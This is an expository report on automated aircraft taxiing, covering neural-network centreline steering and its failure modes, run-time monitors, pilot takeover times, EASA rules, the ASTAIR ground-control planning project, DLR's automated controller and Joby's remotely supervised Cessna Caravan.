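Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the line and pointing 5 degrees to the right. With right counted as positive, the law gives −1.48 − 2.2 = −3.68, so the nose wheel turns about 3.7 degrees to the left. The correction shrinks as the aircraft returns to the line.

The law cannot correct a bad estimate. If the network always estimated the heading 5 degrees too far to the right, the aircraft would drift left until the position term cancelled the false heading term, about 3 m from the centreline. It would then continue parallel to the line, because the software would calculate that no steering was needed. An error that changes direction from one image to the next does less harm, because the corrections largely cancel out.

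### What misleads the network

An early version of camera-guided taxiing worked well in good conditions. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) ran their own small network 400 times under four types of cloud, starting the aircraft up to 5 m from the centreline and angled up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and never much more than 1 m.

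A search algorithm then found small changes to the images that would push the aircraft 10 m off the line. It altered 26 images taken a second apart, changing each pixel by no more than 2.8% of the range from black to white. Slightly larger random changes never pushed the aircraft beyond 5 m, so dirt or glare is unlikely to produce the same effect by chance. However, the search exposed a real weakness by steering the aircraft across the centreline in the gaps between the painted dashes, where the image contains less information about position.

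Ordinary scenery was a bigger problem. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a team from Boeing and two University of California campuses (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position in simulation. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because it could start up to 8 m and 30 degrees off, the team gave it ten seconds to get within that limit, after which it had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

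The network performed badly in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera's view and made the results erratic. This problem disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft did worst at an intersection with another runway, where the painted markings are interrupted, and typically strayed about 30 m beyond the permitted limit there. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the aircraft met the requirement in all the cases that had failed, so the steering law was not at fault.

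Retraining the network on more varied images helped a good deal.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still strayed several metres at the intersection and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the team trained an already retrained network further with added intersection images, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A developer who fixes one weakness therefore has to retest everything else. The starting positions were harsher than in a normal taxi, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, but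 any aircraft could encounter the shadow and the intersection.

Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the system was safe instead of testing it on a sample of situations. They trained a second network to generate a runway image for any position and heading, and connected it to the steering network. Verification software could then calculate the full range of possible steering angles in each situation. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting point on it if its heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of the right heading, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

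The proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, and those came from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, although these were among the conditions in which Boeing's version had failed. The proof also doesn't cover noise in the image. When *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel, an aircraft that started 5 m off the line could not be relied on to be within 1 m of it after 100 m of taxiing, even at a 90% confidence level.

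Definitions of failure also vary widely. Boeing allowed a deviation of 1.5 m from the centreline, but Katz and colleagues counted a failure only at 10 m, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) at more than 8 m or 35 degrees. A large airliner 8 m off the centre of a 23-metre taxiway would already have wheels on the grass, so a proof of safety by that standard would be of little use to an airline.

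### Finding the aircraft on the airport map

TaxiNet can estimate how far the aircraft is from a line, but not which line it is following or how far along it has gone. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that estimates the aircraft's position anywhere on the airport, as a backup for satellite navigation. A neural network marks the pixels that show pavement, taxiway centrelines and hold lines. The software then uses a detailed map to draw what the camera should see from several possible positions, compares these drawings with the real view, and combines the result with the aircraft's measured speed and heading.

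In 60 simulated daytime runs at Ohio University Airport, the median error was 7 cm sideways and just under 2 m along the taxiway, which is accurate enough to follow a centreline and stop at a hold line. But nine runs ended with an error of more than 10 m, and in the worst 5% the average error was about 37 m or more, which could put an aircraft on a runway. Most of the failures happened on long straight stretches with few markings in view, where the camera image looks nearly the same from many positions. The system's position estimate was centred on the correct position at the start of each run, so in these failures it lost track of the aircraft's position along the way.

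Unlike TaxiNet, this system also reports how uncertain its estimate is. After Prince and colleagues corrected the uncertainty figures, the figures were off by at most about nine percentage points, averaged over all the runs. Some dangerous cases don't show up in this average. In one failed run they show, the estimate was far from the true position and the reported uncertainty was too low, so a crew relying on it would have had little warning.

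*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) accounts for uncertainty within the control software, which works out a set of positions that the camera image could plausibly represent and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. The taxiing test used a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway, a setup very different from an airliner.

### Monitors that slow or stop the aircraft

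A run-time monitor is separate software that checks the network while the aircraft is moving and intervenes when the network's estimates look unreliable. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes one that the avionics company Collins Aerospace built for centreline tracking. It estimates the aircraft's position independently of the network, preferably from satellite signals, otherwise from conventional image processing, and as a last resort from inertial sensors. It also checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training images.

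The monitor can command NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway. To demonstrate the monitor, Collins deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. Cofer's slides show the monitor intervening but do not give detection rates.

Three later studies report figures, all from simulated images or runs. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, calculated which starting positions would lead TaxiNet off the runway and trained a second network to recognise images seen from those positions. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, used a network that learns to compress and redraw its training images.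 It redraws unfamiliar images badly, and a large mismatch between the original and the redrawn image triggers the brakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) examined the steering network's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany large errors.

| Monitor | Problems detected | False alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 90–97% of dangerous images, depending on airport and cloud | No separate figure; 90–98% of all images classified correctly | Reduces speed slightly for each flagged image |
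| Sinha and colleagues | At least 95% of serious estimation errors at a 5% risk setting | Close to zero at that setting | Brakes to a stop |
| *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* | No figure | No figure; 17.9% of images failed the check, rightly or wrongly | Takes another image; aborts after repeated failures |

Sinha and colleagues have the strongest results. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more, in which rain, snow or darkness could reduce visibility partway through. At a 10% risk setting, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The remaining stops were unnecessary, although most were probably not strictly false alarms, because the network's estimate was wrong. The guarantee holds only if conditions in service resemble those in the calibration runs. After a stop, the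 aircraft cannot return to normal operation by itself, so someone would have to restart it or taxi it by hand.

The monitor by Gupta and colleagues detects problems well but slows the aircraft only gradually. It reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. The system can process 25 images per second, so even if the monitor flagged every one, it would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop an aircraft moving at 5 m/s. This may be one reason why, in their test, it only reduced the share of starting positions from which the aircraft left the runway from about 26% to 18%. It also missed problems caused by yellow lines, because none of the runways in its training images had them. This gap matters for a taxi system because taxiway centrelines are yellow.

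Taking a second image makes sense if the first failed by chance. The third study's model treats each check as independent, so the chance of three failures in a row is about 0.6%. But a shadow or fog bank affects many images in succession, so an aircraft that met one would abort much more often than the model predicts.

Instead of stopping, the aircraft could switch to a different network. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines two networks with different weaknesses and describes a monitor designed to select whichever suits the situation, with a conventional system as a last resort. Switching should reduce stops, but the networks may fail together. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet and found that in some positions the versions gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

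None of these monitors detects other traffic. *SAFE-TAXI* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents software that continually limits an uncrewed aircraft's steering and throttle to keep it a set distance from obstacles, and tests it on a small model aeroplane. The software uses the obstacles' positions, so it cannot protect against a cart that the sensors have missed.

### How many seconds a pilot has

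If no monitor intervenes, the pilot has to. An aircraft that points away from the centreline drifts sideways at its speed multiplied by the sine of the heading error. At 5 m/s and 5 degrees, that is 0.44 m/s. With an illustrative 4 m to spare, the aircraft would reach the limit in about 9 seconds. Doubling both the speed and the angle would reduce this to 2.3 seconds.

Braking also takes time, and the aircraft keeps drifting until it stops. The last column of the table allows for this, assuming that the aircraft brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared, the stronger rate in the Darmstadt experiment, and does not change direction.

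| Speed | Heading error | Sideways drift | Time to drift 4 m | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (10 knots) | 5° | 0.44 m/s | 9.2 s | 7.1 s |
| 5 m/s (10 knots) | 10° | 0.87 m/s | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 5° | 0.87 m/s | 4.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 10° | 1.74 m/s | 2.3 s | None |

In the last case, if the pilot braked without steering, the aircraft would move about 7 m sideways before it stopped, so even an instant reaction would be too late. Steering works better. By the equations of motion Katz and colleagues use for the Caravan, turning the nose wheel 5 degrees back towards the line would straighten the aircraft in about a second, with only another 0.9 m of drift. That leaves the pilot 1.8 seconds to notice the problem and turn the tiller. An airliner has a longer wheelbase and turns more slowly, so its pilot would have less time.

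People can easily take that long just to react. Pilots at Darmstadt averaged more than three seconds with the more detailed of Bernatzky's early displays, even though they were expecting a prompt to brake, and the controller at LaGuardia took about five seconds to react to the moving truck. Most research on takeovers comes from road driving, where drivers of automated cars typically need a few seconds to respond to an alarm, and longer if they have been doing something else.

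None of these measurements involves an airline pilot taking the tiller back from failing software. A pilot who is looking ahead with a hand near the tiller might be faster than a distracted driver. But when a network is wrong and reports high confidence, no alarm may sound, and the time in the table starts when the aircraft begins to drift, not when the pilot notices. In the first second at 5 m/s and 5 degrees, the aircraft moves less than half a metre sideways, which would be hard to see from the cockpit.

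A watching pilot is therefore a safeguard at about 10 knots on an open taxiway, if the pilot is looking outside and the heading error is small. At 20 knots, the automated system has to correct the heading or stop the aircraft itself. The same is true at low speed near an obstacle. If a wingtip is 1 m from a parked aircraft, a 5-degree heading error at 5 m/s again leaves 2.3 seconds before contact. A monitor that relies on braking also has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, so the Collins system predicts where the aircraft would stop.

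Pilots are more useful against mistakes that develop slowly or that a centreline monitor cannot detect, such as accurately following the centreline of the wrong taxiway. They can also decide what to do after an automatic stop, particularly if the aircraft has stopped on a runway.

### What regulators ask for

The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They test each requirement and check that the tests have exercised all the code. As Cofer explains, this does not work for a neural network, because nothing in its code can be traced to a requirement. Collins therefore leaves the network unproven and surrounds it with monitors that engineers can verify in the usual way.

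An industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, takes the same approach. Its developers hoped the FAA would accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the network without recertifying the whole aircraft. This was still a goal when Cofer described it in 2020 and did not amount to FAA approval of a network for taxiing an airliner. Neither standard specifies the pilot's duties, so the ordinary US rules on the pilot in command still apply.

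EASA's guidance for machine learning is more specific. He and Schumann list objectives from its first version, published in 2021. A developer has to define the conditions in which the network will work, choose training data to match, and give a quantified guarantee of how it will perform on new data. If the evidence from training and explanation is insufficient, the developer has to add another protection, and a run-time monitor is an obvious candidate. TaxiNet would have trouble meeting the first two objectives, given its results at intersections and in early morning light.

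EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale, a range that includes Boeing's auto-taxi system. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name aerodromes as one possible area.

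In its 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and continued monitoring of its performance. For human oversight, it asks for "a clear and workable human role". EASA slides on ICAO's website connect the subject to the EU AI Act's article on human oversight (Article 14) and list loss of skill as a risk to assess.

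"Workable" should include having enough time for the pilot to step in. A developer who named the pilot as the safeguard against steering errors could meet that condition, at least away from obstacles, by declaring a low maximum speed. Taxiing would take longer. At 10 knots, the 3.7 km Darmstadt route would take about 12 minutes instead of nine.

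## ASTAIR, a project in which controllers supervise planning software

ASTAIR (Auto-Steer Taxi at Airport) is a European research project in which ground controllers in the control tower supervise planning software. The software plans the movements of every aircraft and tug for the next 20 minutes and can issue the clearances, while the controllers watch, add constraints and deal with surprises. A controller often has minutes to change a plan, whereas a pilot supervising software like TaxiNet may have only seconds to correct the aircraft. But the controller is responsible for many aircraft rather than one, and might have to resume directing all of them if the planning failed.

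### From AEON to ASTAIR

SESAR JU's *ASTAIR* gives the project's dates as September 2023 to February 2026 and its cost as about €1.1 million. ENAC, France's civil aviation university, led the work. Its partners were Delft University of Technology, the consultancy Deep Blue, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the company that runs the Paris airports.

ASTAIR grew out of AEON, the earlier project on managing tugs. AEON's software also calculated conflict-free routes, but a person decided whether to use them. Mathieu Cousy, ASTAIR's coordinator, told SESAR JU that the new project "proposes to give AI complete authority" over ground clearances.

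That goes further than the project's formal target, Level 2B on EASA's scale. At Level 2B, the software sends routine clearances without waiting for approval, but the controller can still intervene in any of them. The software would have complete authority only at Level 3, where the controller could no longer intervene. After its workshops, the SESAR Joint Undertaking called Level 2B "particularly challenging", because controllers need an interface that lets them guide the software through situations nobody planned for.

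The software depends on data that airlines, ground handlers and controllers share. According to Garcia and colleagues, an airline can change a flight's off-block time until five minutes beforehand, and arrival times become firm only 10 to 15 minutes ahead. The later part of a 20-minute plan therefore uses times that may still change, so the software has to keep recalculating.

### How the software keeps aircraft apart

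In Delft's planner, aircraft reserve space on the taxiways. *Towards next-generation airport surface movement operations using hierarchical-distributed multi-agent planning* (von der Burg, Kamphof and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as two plans that reserve overlapping places at overlapping times. The planner gives one aircraft priority, and the other has to use the times that remain free.

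Suppose other aircraft have reserved a stretch of taxiway for two periods, 100 to 120 seconds from now and 150 to 170 seconds from now. A third aircraft that needs 25 seconds to pass can use the gap between them, but only if it arrives between 120 and 125 seconds from now. If it would otherwise arrive at 110 seconds, the planner can slow it slightly so that it reaches the stretch on time without stopping.

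The method works only if aircraft hold their speeds. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's official account of its first year, says airports cannot use speed profiles yet because pilots taxiing on jet engines do not control their speed finely enough. ASTAIR expects TaxiBots, aircraft that taxi themselves and driverless "follow me" cars to solve this.

### What the controller can change

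A controller supervising dozens of aircraft needs ways to alter the plan without redrawing each route. Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh present a set of such controls for Delft's planner in *Exploring Human-Automation Interactions in Next-Generation Airport Surface Movement Operations*. They illustrate it with a fictitious controller at Schiphol, Anne van der Waal.

The controller can change conditions for all traffic by blocking a taxiway for maintenance, lowering the speed limit around the stands in bad weather, or giving arrivals priority over departures. The controller can also set conditions for a single aircraft, such as a place where it must wait, the earliest time it may reach its stand, or right of way over another aircraft. The planner then recalculates the affected routes.

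A fast-forward simulation shows how the traffic should develop. Aircraft symbols are green with the engines off, orange during engine start and red with the engines running. When the controller considers a change, "shadow" aircraft mark the positions under the old plan, and grey lines connect them to the new positions. This makes it easy to see which other flights the change would disadvantage.

In one example, the standard pushback would leave one departing aircraft stuck behind another and delay a third. Anne chooses a different pushback path for the first aircraft, which saves it 2 minutes 40 seconds and the third aircraft one minute. Historical data and interviews indicate that real controllers at Schiphol deviate from the standard pushback 20% to 30% of the time.

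Another example shows why planning depends on a person's local knowledge. An aircraft is about to land and would reach its stand about 15 minutes too early, because the stand will be occupied for another 20 minutes. The software offers another stand, a remote holding point, or a slow detour. Anne rejects all three because the airline would probably refuse the other stand, the holding points are full, and a slow aircraft would get in the way of the coming traffic. She picks an unofficial waiting place between two piers, checks it in the simulation and accepts it.

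The software proposed full holding points because it had calculated the three options without considering other traffic. This makes the first answer fast, and a slower calculation then coordinates the chosen route with other aircraft's routes, but the controller has to weed out the impractical suggestions. For one aircraft, Anne has to inspect the original route, compare three alternatives, look half an hour ahead, and devise and check a fourth option, so two blocked stands at once might occupy her completely.

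Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh assume that the software works reliably and that Anne is experienced and well trained. Their examples show that the planner can carry out a controller's instructions, but not that a real controller could give them in time. In one example, an aircraft near the runway has to return to its stand in an emergency, and the planner reroutes the traffic around it. The researchers leave to future work the more urgent case in which the aircraft must stop at once and rescue vehicles have to reach it.

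### What it costs to follow the usual directions

Schiphol's controllers use the main taxiways mostly in one direction. Planning software can send aircraft either way along a taxiway, as long as their times do not overlap. But a controller might not understand the resulting plan, and might be unable to continue it if the software failed. Controllers can therefore choose how closely the planner follows the standard directions.

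The setting works through the cost that the planner assigns to each segment of taxiway:

segment cost = (taxi time + 0.1 s/m × distance) × factor

The planner looks for the routes with the lowest total cost. The factor is 1 for travel in the standard direction and can be higher for travel against it. A 300 m segment at 10 m/s takes 30 seconds, and the distance adds another 30, so the cost is 60 at a factor of 1. The table gives the cost of travelling that segment against the standard direction, and the length of a standard route with the same cost at the same speed.

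| Factor | Cost of 300 m in the wrong direction | Standard route of equal cost | Extra taxi time on the standard route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 m | None |
| 1.2 | 72 | 360 m | 6 s |
| 2 | 120 | 600 m | 30 s |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 m | 2 min |

At a factor of 1.2, the planner chooses the standard route if it is shorter than 360 m, and at a factor of 5, if it is shorter than 1,500 m. At any factor, the planner will still send an aircraft against the flow if the standard route is long enough or other traffic on it causes enough delay. To prevent this, a controller has to block the taxiway.

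Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh tested factors from 1 to 5 on two days of Schiphol traffic. Wrong-way travel fell sharply as the factor rose. Above 1.2, the planner followed the standard directions more closely than the real controllers had on those days, because controllers sometimes send an aircraft the wrong way around another that has stopped to start its engines. Taxi times rose only slightly, even at the higher factors. These allowed long detours, but the planner evidently seldom needed them, probably because a standard route of similar length was usually available.

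This evidence suggests that using routes a person can follow reduces efficiency only slightly, at least at Schiphol. In the example, Anne allows unusual routes while traffic is light and raises the factor as traffic builds up. This somewhat reduces efficiency when the airport most needs it, but that is also when a person would find it hardest to take over. Participants in ASTAIR's workshops similarly recommended that the software use familiar directions and standard holding points, in case a person had to continue from where it stopped.

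A plan may send every aircraft in the usual direction but still have them pass through a junction a few seconds apart, each at a precise speed. A controller could understand such a plan at a glance but be unable to run it by radio. To make a takeover realistic, the planner would also have to leave wider gaps between aircraft, and the published test does not measure how much those gaps would reduce efficiency.

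### When the planner finds no solution

Garcia and colleagues distinguish between cases where the planner cannot find a conflict-free solution and cases where vehicles do not follow the solution it has found. ASTAIR's validation work focused on the first. If new traffic or a new constraint prevents the planner from finding a solution, the system can continue with its previous plan for a limited time, because that plan covers 20 minutes. If the planner still finds nothing, a simpler algorithm takes over. It looks for solutions that are good only locally, and the controller has to pay closer attention.

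This design is sensible because traffic keeps moving when a calculation fails. But the old plan lasts 20 minutes at most, and it may be useful for much less time because it does not account for the change that made the planner fail. If a stand has become unavailable, for example, an aircraft may still be assigned to it under the old plan. Other flights can carry on as before, but the controller has to deal with that aircraft immediately.

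The controller also needs to know which plan is in force. Aircraft following a 15-minute-old plan look much the same on the screen as aircraft following a new one. Garcia and colleagues raise this as a problem of awareness, since the operator has to know both the available level of service and which information the software has processed. A controller who has marked a taxiway as blocked might otherwise assume that the displayed routes already avoid it.

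Failures on the vehicles' side may be harder to contain, because a pilot who misses a turn or brakes for a baggage cart can disrupt the timing of several other aircraft. The planner monitors positions and adjusts routes, and it prompts the controller for help if it finds no workable solution. Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh planned to add failure handling to their model.

### Whether people could take the traffic back

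Some workshop participants saw automation as a way to handle more traffic, and pointed out that a failure would then leave people with a very large workload. They also asked whether the person taking over would have to be a qualified controller. People cannot back up the software if it allows an airport to handle more aircraft than they could manage without it.

Delft's own results make this a serious objection. In *Modelling and Analysis of Autonomous Airport Surface Movement Operations*, von der Burg and Sharpanskykh (2025) simulated full automation using the flight schedules of two of Schiphol's busiest days. Taxi times were 30% lower than in the real operations. Runway capacity also increased, and an airport with spare capacity will be under pressure to sell it.

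A rough calculation shows how a failure might develop. The average number of aircraft taxiing equals the number of movements per minute multiplied by the average taxi time. An airport with 80 movements an hour and an average taxi time of 12 minutes therefore has an average of 16 aircraft taxiing. Suppose automation cuts the taxi time by 30%, to 8.4 minutes, and the airport then increases its traffic by a quarter, to 100 movements an hour.

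| Situation | Movements per hour | Average taxi time | Aircraft taxiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in control today | 80 | 12 min | 16 |
| Software in control, same traffic | 80 | 8.4 min | 11 |
| Software in control, a quarter more traffic | 100 | 8.4 min | 14 |
| People take the extra traffic back | 100 | 12 min | 20 |

When the software fails, the controllers take over 14 aircraft, fewer than they handle today. The number then rises towards 20 over roughly the next 15 minutes, as taxi times return to their old level. It could go higher, because congestion would lengthen taxi times further. The handover therefore need not overwhelm the controllers at first, and they have some time to reduce traffic before the workload becomes too much.

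Keeping departing aircraft at their stands would reduce the flow. If half the movements are departures, stopping all pushbacks would halve it. But arriving aircraft need those stands, and the ASTAIR workshops found that stands often limit an airport more than its runways do. Aircraft due to land within 15 minutes are already in the air and would have to land, wait or divert.

The radio is another limit. When an airport changes the runways in use, controllers can work out new routes quickly, but calling every pilot takes a long time. The software might need a few minutes to calculate the new routes and could then send them all at once. After a failure, controllers would have to call pilots one at a time again, and the pilots would have become used to digital messages.

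The objection therefore holds against a permanent increase in traffic if people are the only backup. It is much weaker if the airport uses the software to move today's traffic more smoothly and keeps enough controllers on duty. Staffing matters as much as traffic. Automation is proposed partly because controllers are in short supply, and if one person supervises what three used to control, a handover could fail even with no increase in traffic.

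ASTAIR's simpler algorithm would spare people from taking over everything if the main planner ran out of time on a difficult problem. It would not help if the airport lost its position data or its digital link to the aircraft, because both algorithms need them.

DLR has tested a related idea with airborne traffic. According to DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, European controllers working with a "digital controller" for radar safely handled up to 125% of their airspace's declared capacity. That figure applies only while the digital controller is working. If it stopped at that level of traffic, the human controller would have a quarter more aircraft than the declared limit, and airborne aircraft cannot stop and wait.

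### The workshops and the 2025 simulation

ASTAIR developed its concept with its intended users. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the team held workshops with staff and experts from Charles de Gaulle, Frankfurt and Schiphol airports and chose eight situations to study, including a late departure, an arrival without a stand, a change of runways and a failure of the automation. Controllers tried a simulated prototype in June and July 2024, but they had time for only three of the eight situations, which did not include automation failure.

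In the main simulation, held at ENAC from 12 to 16 May 2025, experts in airport operations worked through scripted scenarios set at Charles de Gaulle and Schiphol, with both normal traffic and unexpected events (ENAC, *ASTAIR project*, 2025). The team collected the experts' opinions of the concept, the software's behaviour and the displays. ENAC states that the session "wasn't about measuring performance".

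Opinions are useful at this stage because an experienced controller can spot an unworkable procedure long before anyone can measure its effects. But opinions cannot show how quickly a supervisor would notice a bad plan, or how many aircraft that supervisor could take over. People are poor judges of how they would perform after months of watching software that nearly always works. CORDIS's *Project Results* lists an overall validation report that combines the project's assessments.

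The firmest numerical results concern the planner. Besides the 30% cut in taxi times, von der Burg and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that the planner could handle at least as many runway movements as large European airports do. These results are for simulated aircraft that carry out instructions automatically. The 30% figure also comes from comparing a simulation with real days, when pilots hesitated, passengers were late and controllers had other things to do. The gain at a working airport would probably be smaller. The results also don't show how well a person could supervise the planner.

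### Who is responsible for a speed

Today pilots choose their own taxi speed and are responsible for avoiding collisions. If the software issued a speed clearance of 16 knots and the aircraft hit a truck, the pilot could say they were following an instruction. Garcia and colleagues conclude that an airport that issued speed clearances would assume responsibility for incidents, and they list full responsibility for the taxi phase among the three main obstacles to using the system.

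One proposed solution is to make the speed a recommendation. The pilot can still slow down and remains responsible, and the planner allows for pilots not following the advice exactly. This requires wider gaps between aircraft. NASA's simulator pilots were given a continually updated target speed and arrived within 10 seconds of the required time on average. At 8 m/s, 10 seconds is 80 m in either direction, so a planner that allowed for this error would lose much of the precision that made the plan attractive.

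Another option is to tell the pilot when to reach a certain point and let them choose the speed. This keeps responsibility where it is now, but the plan may no longer be free of conflicts along the way. Suppose two pilots each have 100 seconds to cover 600 m. One holds 6 m/s throughout. The other does 10 m/s for the first 50 seconds and then 2 m/s. Both arrive on time, but halfway through, one has covered 300 m and the other 500 m. An aircraft crossing the route between those points could be safe from one and in the path of the other. Workshop participants also warned that if the targets changed often, pilots would trust them less and have more work.

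The third proposal is to put tug drivers in charge of taxiing while they tow an aircraft. Drivers work at the same airport every day and would know the system well, whereas a visiting crew might see it twice a year. The change would also reduce pilots' workload. But it reverses the arrangement for TaxiBot at Schiphol, where the pilot is responsible while the tug is attached. The pilot would still control the aircraft's brakes, and the captain would still have legal authority over the aircraft. The proposal also mostly shifts the problem from pilots to drivers, because a driver who follows the software's speed and hits a truck has the same defence as a pilot.

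Advisory speeds seem the most practical of the three for now, because they need no change in the law and pilots can ignore them when something is in the way. They fit one participant's view that "AI can plan, but execution should remain human". They would work much less well for an aircraft that taxis itself, since nobody aboard would be deciding whether to follow them.

Because people remain accountable at Level 2B, a controller could be held responsible for a clearance that the software sent while they were dealing with another aircraft. This is reasonable only if the controller had a real chance to see the clearance and stop it.

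### DLR's automated ground controller

AutoTraMICS, DLR's prototype for Hamburg, gives controllers such a chance, though a short one. ASTAIR's controls mostly let them shape a plan minutes ahead, while much of the AutoTraMICS display, designed by Nöhren and colleagues, shows what the software will do next. Thirty seconds before the software sends a command, a coloured ring appears around the aircraft and grows more solid as the moment approaches. Purple means that the aircraft will start its engines or move, and blue means that it will stop.

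If the software handled, for example, 40 movements an hour with three commands each, it would send a command every 30 seconds on average. That is enough time to check one command, but a controller who checked each one thoroughly would do nothing else. Supervisors would probably learn which commands to look at and let the rest through unchecked, which is efficient but weakens the argument that a person has approved everything.

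When the software changes a route, the controller can accept or reject the change. If the controller does neither within ten seconds, the change takes effect. This default makes sense for an aircraft that has already taken a wrong turn and needs a new route, but ten seconds without a response is weak evidence that the controller agrees, since someone talking on the radio could easily miss the change.

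The prototype handles planning failures more abruptly than ASTAIR. Its algorithm relies partly on chance and may find no conflict-free plan on the first attempt, though it often succeeds on the second or third. If an unresolved conflict is less than a minute away, the software orders an aircraft to stop. At a crossing, the aircraft that would arrive first continues and the other waits. If two aircraft are heading towards each other with no way around, both stop and the controller has to resolve the conflict. The software releases its own holds once the conflict is over, but it cannot release a hold the controller has ordered.

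Nöhren and colleagues expect this to prevent any collision between aircraft as long as the position data are correct and the pilots obey instructions. Position data can be inadequate, as at LaGuardia, where the system could not track the fire trucks.

A green, yellow or red signal shows the controller how well the system is performing. Red means that the software can no longer guarantee safety and the controller must step in immediately. A large button switches the system to manual. Switching to manual leaves less doubt about who is in control than ASTAIR's change to a simpler algorithm, but it also returns all the radio work to the controller at once, possibly at the worst moment.

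DLR scheduled trials with controllers for June 2024 to test whether these displays would keep them sufficiently aware of the traffic. Its later work on automated apron control cut emissions by more than 30% in simulation through better timing of pushback, towing and engine start.

Nöhren and colleagues also expect that controllers who used the automation around the clock would see their skills decline or even vanish without daily practice, and note that only longer studies could measure this. Leaving runway crossings to people keeps them involved but gives them no practice in routing 15 aircraft at once. An airport could switch to manual control during quiet hours, when this would be safest, but controllers would then be practising on the traffic that is easiest to take over from the automation.

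## Joby's Cessna Caravan, taxied under remote supervision

ASTAIR's controllers would supervise the plan while pilots or tug drivers stayed with each aircraft. Joby Aviation, a US air taxi company, has moved the pilot in command to the ground as well. In September 2026 its converted Cessna Caravan, the type of small turboprop that TaxiNet steered in simulation, crossed the United States, taxiing, taking off and landing automatically. A remote pilot supervised it over a data link, and a safety pilot sat in the cockpit in case the automation failed.

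### The September 2026 crossing

Joby Aviation's press release *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (18 September 2026) reports a 3,199-mile flight from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, with stops at Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. Supervisors worked from Joby's autonomy headquarters in California and from Shaw, up to 2,323 miles from the aircraft. The safety pilot made no control inputs.

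Some coverage omitted the safety pilot. The summary of *Look, Ma, no pilot* (Komando, 2026) says the Caravan made the trip "with no pilot on board", but a safety pilot was aboard, as *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports. The same mistake appeared a year earlier in the headline of General Aviation News' *Caravan flies 7,000 miles without a pilot* (2025), about flights over Hawaii and the Pacific, although the article itself mentions a safety pilot.

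"No control inputs" describes only the person in the cockpit. The remote pilot could also send commands, and Joby has not published how many the crossing needed. An earlier demonstration suggests that the number matters. *Human in the Loop* (Weitering, 2022) describes a ride in a Caravan operated by Xwing, the start-up whose technology Joby bought in 2024. Xwing said the system could avoid hazards automatically, but on that flight people on the ground made every change to the planned path.

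Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for the system. Most of those hours were presumably in the air, so they provide little evidence about the few minutes of taxiing before and after each flight.

### How a taxi clearance reaches the aircraft

The remote pilot serves as pilot in command, supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic controllers over the aircraft's standard radios, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026). *Autonomous aircraft* (Paul and Murphy, 2024) describes how Xwing's version worked. The aircraft's radio received the controller's call on the usual frequency, and onboard equipment digitized the voice and sent it to the supervisor over the data link. The supervisor's reply was sent back to the aircraft, which transmitted it as an ordinary radio call.

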